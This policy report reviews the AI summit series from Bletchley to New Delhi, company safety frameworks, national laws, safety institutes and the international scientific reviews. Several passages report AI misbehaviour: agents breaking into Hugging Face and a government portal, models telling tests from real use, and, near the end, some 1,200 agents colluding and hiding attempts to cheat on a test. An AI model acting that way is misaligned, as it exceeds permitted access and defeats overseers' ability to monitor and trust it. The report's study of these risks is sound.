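France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, which reflected its aims. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and France as a place to invest in it. India co-hosted, and more than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. The French programme covered jobs, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* had also described safety as a core component of the plans, within a track called "Trust". By the end, France had announced investment pledges worth more than €109 billion.

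The final statement reflects the broader programme (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories set priorities such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. They announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

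On safety, they commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", and said they would keep addressing risks to information integrity. The statement has nothing on weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. It also has nothing on thresholds for severe risk, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare proposals on them for Paris.

The Canadian list has 60 signatories (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission), while CSIS counted 61. China signed, but the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye did not, although all six had signed at Bletchley.

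Vice President JD Vance stated the American position most clearly in his speech on 11 February. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he told the audience, saying he had come to talk about opportunity (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's best and the United States the partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

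Vance argued that restricting AI now would favour the large companies already in the market and hold back one of the most promising technologies in generations. He wanted international rules that would help people build AI, and invited other countries to follow the American model. He also warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He did not address the concern that had brought governments to Bletchley, that a company's mistakes can also harm its competitors and people in other countries.

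The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, the Law Gazette reported. According to press reports cited by CSIS, it disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the Americans had asked for no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The published statement mentions both the environment and the United Nations, so the refusal is consistent with The Times's report on those two points. Existential risk is not mentioned, but it could have been left out without American pressure. RUSI notes that a draft leaked on the first morning already made only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley.

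Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. When reporters suggested that Britain was following the United States, a spokesman for the prime minister replied, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

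Britain objected to a real weakness in the Paris text, but that may not be the whole reason it declined to sign. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has nothing about global governance and refers to security only in general terms.

The Paris summit disappointed many who had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, so that governments could concentrate on what they had already promised elsewhere.

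### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the largest AI summit so far, the AI Impact Summit, and presented it as the first in the series to take place in the global South. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that some 300,000 people attended and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. India wanted to spread the use of AI in developing countries, show off its own industry, and offer itself as a technology partner to governments wary of relying on the United States or China.

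India's public broadcaster reported on 21 February that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). More joined later, and the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries that signed at Bletchley but are not on the list.

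Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Its differences from the Paris text largely explain the American endorsement. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel, and had written of gender equality and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi declaration omits all of this and refers instead to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to respecting national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, a position consistent with endorsing this text. Brookings takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Kratsios also had a commercial reason for goodwill, because he was there to promote American AI exports.

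China's reasons for signing are harder to document. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* cites one participant who said Chinese delegates were almost absent because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. But China had already signed in Paris, where wider access to AI was a leading theme, and the New Delhi text added no commitments beyond those it had accepted there. Neither power took on any duty to test models, share chips or report accidents.

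The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the document, which is about three pages long. The endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. In diplomatic language, "take note of" means acknowledging that something exists without promising to act on it.

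Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the New Delhi declaration. The signatories at Bletchley had written of catastrophic harm, whereas those in New Delhi noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi signatories also recognised the development of a shared library of tools and best practices for trustworthy AI, which could help a government with few experts of its own. Safety and testing came up often in the summit's discussions, according to Brookings, but those discussions left governments with nothing to carry out.

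The negotiators of the New Delhi declaration had settled on voluntary language, with no mention of risk, more than a week before the delegations met. A revised draft dated 10 February, which EU officials circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), is almost word for word the same as the final text. Many expected the declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on the Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The earlier draft indicates that the hosts did not use this delay to strip the text to win over the Americans.

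### Did the wider agenda weaken the summits?

The critics' case can be made from the main texts alone.

| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China | Strongest wording on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or problems of control |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
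| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Risks to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" |

As the number of endorsers roughly tripled, governments stopped writing about the dangers that had led them to meet. The critics add that the timing was bad, because the models became much more capable over the same period. They also object that a summit covering every AI topic loses its focus on the most capable systems. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that other bodies, including the United Nations and the G20, already discuss AI and development, but no other forum is devoted to those systems.

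Defenders of the wider agenda reply that most states have other worries. A country with no frontier developer and few data centres may fear exclusion from AI more than disaster, and has little reason to send its leaders to a meeting about restricting systems it cannot afford. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and international security, argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not win broad support unless the same deal includes access to AI (ICT4Peace, 2026). The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful technology. On this view, the Paris and New Delhi summits worked on the access part of such a deal, and the safety part could follow.

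The defenders are probably right about what a global agreement would need. The summits are weaker evidence that most states would stay away from a meeting about risk, because nobody has invited most states to one. Britain chose to leave most countries out of Bletchley, and among those it did invite, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the declaration. Paris and New Delhi also haven't produced the bargain that ICT4Peace describes, in which developing countries get something of value and the leading powers accept limits in return. In New Delhi, developing countries got voluntary frameworks, and nobody accepted limits.

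Seoul is the best evidence that a summit with a broad agenda can still produce a serious text on safety. Ministers there covered innovation, inclusivity and energy use in the same document that described models evading human oversight. Between Seoul and Paris the host changed, the guest list grew and a new American administration took office, so it is impossible to say how much the breadth of the agenda weakened the later texts. The table does suggest a limit on what any host can achieve, since the United States and China have endorsed the same summit text only when it committed them to nothing specific.

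### Geneva, the Emirates and plans for reform

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. That will be the longest gap between summits; the first was six months. The Swiss plan a more modest event than India's, with ministers as the main guests and a budget of about six million francs. Swiss politicians from several parties want the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. A ministerial meeting suits that demand, because the ministers' session in Seoul produced the most specific government text so far. But a smaller event could still keep the broad agenda of the last two summits.

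The United Arab Emirates will follow as host in 2028. Like Switzerland, it signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations and the ministers' statement in Seoul. Two of the first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are based there, so it has a more direct stake in rules for developers than most hosts would.

Each host so far has largely chosen its own theme, and no permanent staff follow up on what the previous summit agreed. This helps explain how a promise such as the one on thresholds could lapse without any government having to announce that it was dropping it. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, committed to filling part of this gap by tracking past and future summit commitments and sending recommendations to the Swiss hosts.

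In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had proposed a more thorough reform that would split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with governing the most advanced AI, and would bring together the leading companies and the states that have such systems or legal authority over their developers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would consider how AI could serve the public interest. Any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1.

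The rest of the proposal is meant to keep promises alive from one summit to the next:

- a small core staff would stay on from summit to summit, alongside a team that each host appoints
- the previous, current and next hosts would work together on a plan covering several years
- Track 1 members would choose hosts two years ahead, from competing bids
- officials and ministers would meet between the annual summits to check progress and respond to new developments.

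The proposal's drafters showed foresight in warning that too wide a scope could entangle the summits in quarrels over matters such as social media. Weeks later, Vance used part of his Paris speech to attack the EU's rules on online content. The proposal also had wide professional backing, with co-authors from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several other Chinese institutions, though according to the memo not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

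States outside Track 1 would have no vote on who hosts the summits and no say in the agenda on frontier AI, though they would bear many of the risks under discussion. Australia might qualify for Track 1 through its expertise or its plans for regulation, but Kenya probably would not. Velasco and colleagues leave the criteria open and suggest reviewing them periodically, so a host could interpret them generously. The two tracks could also drift apart, leaving no forum for the trade ICT4Peace has in mind, in which states accept limits in exchange for access.

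In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that the series had grown and had hosts lined up through 2028, but still relied on informal arrangements and an improvised secretariat. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable staff, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings between summits, so that a bigger public event would not crowd out the work on frontier AI.

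Others would move that work out of the summits. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the London institute Chatham House during the week of the New Delhi summit, argues that the event was too crowded and had too many agendas to advance international governance. It recommends developing solutions in small expert or regional meetings and taking them to large gatherings once they have support. Scientists can often talk across political divides that stop ministers, and a state such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could sponsor the results. Twenty specialists, for example, could draft a definition of a serious AI incident in a week, which a large meeting of heads of government will not do.

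Chatham House acknowledges that small meetings have their own problem with representation, because whoever convenes them can reproduce the existing imbalance of power. Even if specialists at such a meeting gave the ministers in Geneva a finished text on reporting incidents, with deadlines and a list of offices to call, it would bind American and Chinese developers only if their governments, or the companies themselves, adopted it.

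## Did the summits change what companies and governments do?

Some companies and governments have since taken steps called for at the summits, but they may have done so for other reasons. Three questions help to judge whether a summit led to a given step: whether anyone promised it there, whether the resulting law or policy refers to that promise, and whether the step would probably have happened anyway.

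Only the last question, whether a summit caused the change, needs guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2024 without the Seoul summit. A summit probably mattered little if officials were already drafting a law before it met, or if a government that signed nothing passed a similar law. When companies publish for the first time just before a summit deadline, the summit probably mattered a good deal.

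### Who published a safety framework?

Companies' safety frameworks are the best evidence that a summit can change behaviour. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish one before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. An early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had no framework.

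Some of the companies that published still fell short of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each company against every part of the commitment when the deadline passed. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part. Anthropic received the best grade, a B−, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes the group's results as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

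Ten months after the deadline, none of the six original signatories that missed it had published a framework that METR counted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, two more than the original ten. The additions came from Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined the commitments after Seoul and brought the total to twenty. Two of the six that missed the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

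Some of these documents predate the Seoul summit. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September, before Bletchley. OpenAI (2025), in a progress report for the Paris summit, dates its framework to December 2023. But METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, and by about the time of the Paris summit its list had eleven. Some of the other companies might have published eventually anyway, but it is hard to explain why so many did so in those few months without the promise they had made in Seoul.

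### How do outsiders grade the frameworks?

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company frameworks shows which parts are missing but doesn't score them. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards. Eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

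In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score a little over half, so companies could close much of the gap to a full score without new scientific advances.

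All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", and several measured their own risk against their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

The benchmark is hard to meet because aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, but could not see how well a company acted on it. A score of 18 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, but much better evidence that outsiders would struggle to prove it had broken a commitment.

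The Future of Life Institute assesses companies on more than the documents. For the July 2026 edition of its assessment, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public material and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

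| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

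Signing alone made no visible difference to a company's grades. Z.ai signed and has the same two grades as Alibaba, which did not. The same is true of Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not. Small differences in the table mean little, because the reviewers chose their own weights and mostly had to rely on what companies said about themselves.

Companies split in a similar way over an older set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges they began making in July 2023, before any summit. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten averaged about 41. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. This is probably because companies with safety staff and an interest in the subject keep such promises more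 often, whoever asked for them.

### Promises in dispute, and promises rewritten

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing and that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model. Google published the card later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, set out its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

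A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. No one was responsible for deciding whether Google had kept those commitments. Publishing a safety report weeks after the public has started using a model defeats much of the report's purpose, but the Seoul commitments set no date for reporting on a new model, and the letter itself asked Google to adopt a timetable.

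According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, four other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the panel's complaint that the companies were "moving the goalposts".

Anthropic is the most telling case because it wrote the first such policy and gets the best grades. It retreated from its pause commitment in version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. METR lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more since February 2026. Frequent revision can be a good sign when the science moves quickly, but it also makes it hard to hold a company to its policy.

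Some of the four companies now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind, which is a prisoner's dilemma, but this was also true in May 2024, when the companies promised to stop without any such condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a slowdown if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. No company can arrange that alone, so the pledge now depends on governments.

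### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain's AI safety institute, which dates from Bletchley, is the government measure most closely linked to a summit, though it grew out of a frontier AI taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. The Biden administration announced an American institute in the same week as Bletchley, just after the president signed an executive order on AI. Both governments would probably have learned to test models without the summit, but it gave them a shared date and an example that others could copy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety or security institutes have spread to more countries.

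The British and American AI safety institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, to emphasize national security and crime. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No summit text had asked for either change. Both institutes answer to their own governments, whose priorities had changed.

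The British institute still tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But in October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* said the institute had "once again" obtained early access to major American models, which implies that it had lost that access for a time. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords, all on statutory powers for the institute.

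### New laws, and one that never came

Britain hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, but it has no frontier AI law. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026, criticised the lack of a bill or consultation since then, although ministers had spoken of a draft by the end of 2024. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that there was still no bill by the autumn of 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

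A backbench MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such bills rarely pass without government support, which this one lacks. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said the government was looking at incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans had no timetable and placed no obligation on developers.

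Britain has not broken a promise to other governments by not legislating, because the Bletchley signatories only agreed that each would write its own policies. But if hosting a summit created much pressure to legislate, that pressure should have been strongest in Britain.

The European Union did legislate, but it began before the summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than two years before Bletchley, and the Act's legal duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Until formal standards arrive, which will not be before August 2027, developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position.

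The code calls for much the same document as the Seoul commitments did. Each signatory must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that divides each serious risk into measurable levels, at least one of them higher than its model has reached. Because the framework goes to a regulator, Mistral may have submitted one that the public has not seen. The EU would have regulated these models without the Seoul summit. The summit's contribution, if any, was to make safety frameworks common enough for the code's drafters to build on.

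The Seoul summit may have helped to speed up South Korea's AI Basic Act and strengthen its safety provisions, but Korean legislators had already worked on versions of the bill for years, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved one in February 2023. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, seven months after the summit, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The act also gives a legal basis to the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in late 2026 the duties largely carry no penalties.

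China's government made no promise about risk thresholds in Seoul, but in December 2024 a group of Chinese companies including DeepSeek adopted their own AI Safety Commitments. The wording mirrors the Seoul text, according to a Carnegie Endowment article.

Chinese law developed separately. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the binding rules deal mainly with content. Providers must remove unlawful material, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Some of these rules date from January 2023, before any summit. Wider risks fall under the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which calls for a database of AI vulnerabilities and for sharing information about threats with other countries. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework by June 2026, so there is little sign yet that the borrowed wording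 has changed what they disclose.

### From pledge to legal duty in California

California turned the companies' own frameworks into a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener had first introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

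Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies would check their claims. By then the largest American developers had all published frameworks, so a law could require what they were already doing. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that a narrower bill, SB 53, would follow the group's advice. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. The bill also lacked the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

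In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks. The important change under SB 53 is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A developer that departs from its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and it may not mislead the public about its compliance. It can revise the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It targets catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures some 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

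The first public dispute came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute resembles the one over Gemini, except that a court could now settle it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

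A law of this kind may also encourage companies to promise less. When frameworks were only pledges, a company faced no legal penalty for breaking a strong commitment to pause. Now it can be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to soften the commitment. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in the month after SB 53 took effect, though the timing doesn't show why. Lawmakers who want strong frameworks will probably have to specify what the frameworks must contain.

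SB 53 does badly on the first two parts of the test, because California had signed no summit text and the clause that creates the duty doesn't mention one. On the third part, SB 1047 shows that the state already wanted a frontier AI law before the Seoul summit, but the summit probably influenced the form of the law that passed. If only two or three companies had written frameworks, the rest could have told legislators that the idea was untried.

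Other states have taken up the approach, and for now the pledge to two foreign governments has its strongest legal basis in a few American states. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, but Wiener wants Congress to adopt SB 53 as the national standard.

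### Do politics, markets and incidents explain more?

A sceptic could explain most of these events without the summits. Elections led to the American institute's renaming, a governor's veto shaped SB 53, and British ministers delayed their own bill. Commercial pressure explains why companies drop promises their competitors haven't made.

Governments and companies have moved faster after incidents than after any declaration. Australia signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul but went without a reporting law for years. Albanese announced one seven weeks after he disclosed the Medicare breach. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked the state to make the law stricter, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder smaller competitors.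 In September, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Audits had been too controversial to include in SB 53 a year earlier.

The US administration rejects global rules for AI, and its most forceful step in 2026 was also not a result of the summits. In June, days after Anthropic publicly released its new model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department used its existing power to impose export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad. It later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model.

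The sceptic's account is right about most of the timing and about who acted, but it explains the laws that came before the incidents less well. The EU finished its code and California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any AI agent had broken into Hugging Face or a government portal. Despite their different legal traditions and politics, both chose the same instrument, a framework in which the developer sets thresholds and explains its safeguards. Both could have taken the idea directly from METR or Anthropic, but a practice that three companies followed in the summer of 2024 had become normal for the industry by the following spring, and the Seoul deadline best explains that change.

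## How do states build a shared picture of the risks?

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will find it hard to agree on precautions, and companies' own safety frameworks will not resolve the disagreement. Since Bletchley, governments have set up three shared sources of evidence. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that began as a summit project. A UN panel does similar work for every member state. A network of AI safety institutes tests models jointly. The United States belongs to the network but has opposed the panel and withdrawn its support from the report. China takes part in the report and the panel but is outside the network.

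### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, senior scientists and a panel of government nominees then commented on a fuller version. The writers made the final decision on every comment, so no government could veto a sentence. The writers made no policy recommendations.

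Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the second International AI Safety Report. The countries are the Bletchley signatories minus the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The US Commerce Department was named on the first edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the result, and they gave no public reason. They may have disliked the findings, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international cooperation, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier.

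Backing the report does not commit a government to its findings. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China has therefore not formally accepted any of the findings. Its scientists were still well placed to influence them, since the senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. China Daily highlighted the report's coverage of China's own safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The listed industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developer.

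The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The table gives four of the second edition's assessments, based on evidence published before December 2025.

| Risk | What the evidence showed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders would gain more |
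| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | How far practical obstacles still stop people |
| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the abilities needed for it, but more of them could tell a test from real use | Whether tests were missing dangerous abilities |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment, but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations | How large the effect would become |

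Bengio and colleagues used "loss of control" only for a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so the summer's breaches do not contradict their finding. The breaches did show that agents could do serious damage well before that point.

At a session in New Delhi on 20 February, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio warned about agents that run for long periods, hold login credentials and use the internet with little human oversight. This was a fairly exact description of the danger seen in the breaches that Anthropic later disclosed, the earliest of which took place in April. A scientific review can identify a type of accident in advance, but it does not oblige anyone to prevent it.

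### Forty scientists and a contested vote

UN members agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

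The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the UN dialogue it informs a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing that member's close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

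WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, even though the United States did not. China and Russia also voted in favour. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue".

Two of the panel's 40 members are American, two are Chinese, and eight come from African countries. The panel therefore draws on a much wider range of countries than the laboratories it studies, which are American and Chinese. The US government's objection does not stop American scientists from contributing, but it makes it easier for the government to disregard what they write.

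### What the UN panel has found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It is much broader than the safety report, covering health, education, jobs, human rights and culture as well as security. The members say they broadly agree with its contents, though none has to endorse every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited evidence on jobs from two countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from American evidence.

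On weapons, it concluded, much as Bengio and colleagues did, that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. It also counted more than 40 kinds of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that few of them include a way to measure whether they work.

The panel's founding resolution limits it to the non-military domain, so it cannot assess weapons systems or AI in military command. This largely excludes the risk of accidental military escalation, even though a shared account accepted by both Washington and Beijing might matter most for that risk.

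The panel can also issue short thematic briefs between annual reports. It released the first on 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool not designed for communication between agents. They hid their attempts to cheat on the test, and some gave up their own chances for the group's benefit.

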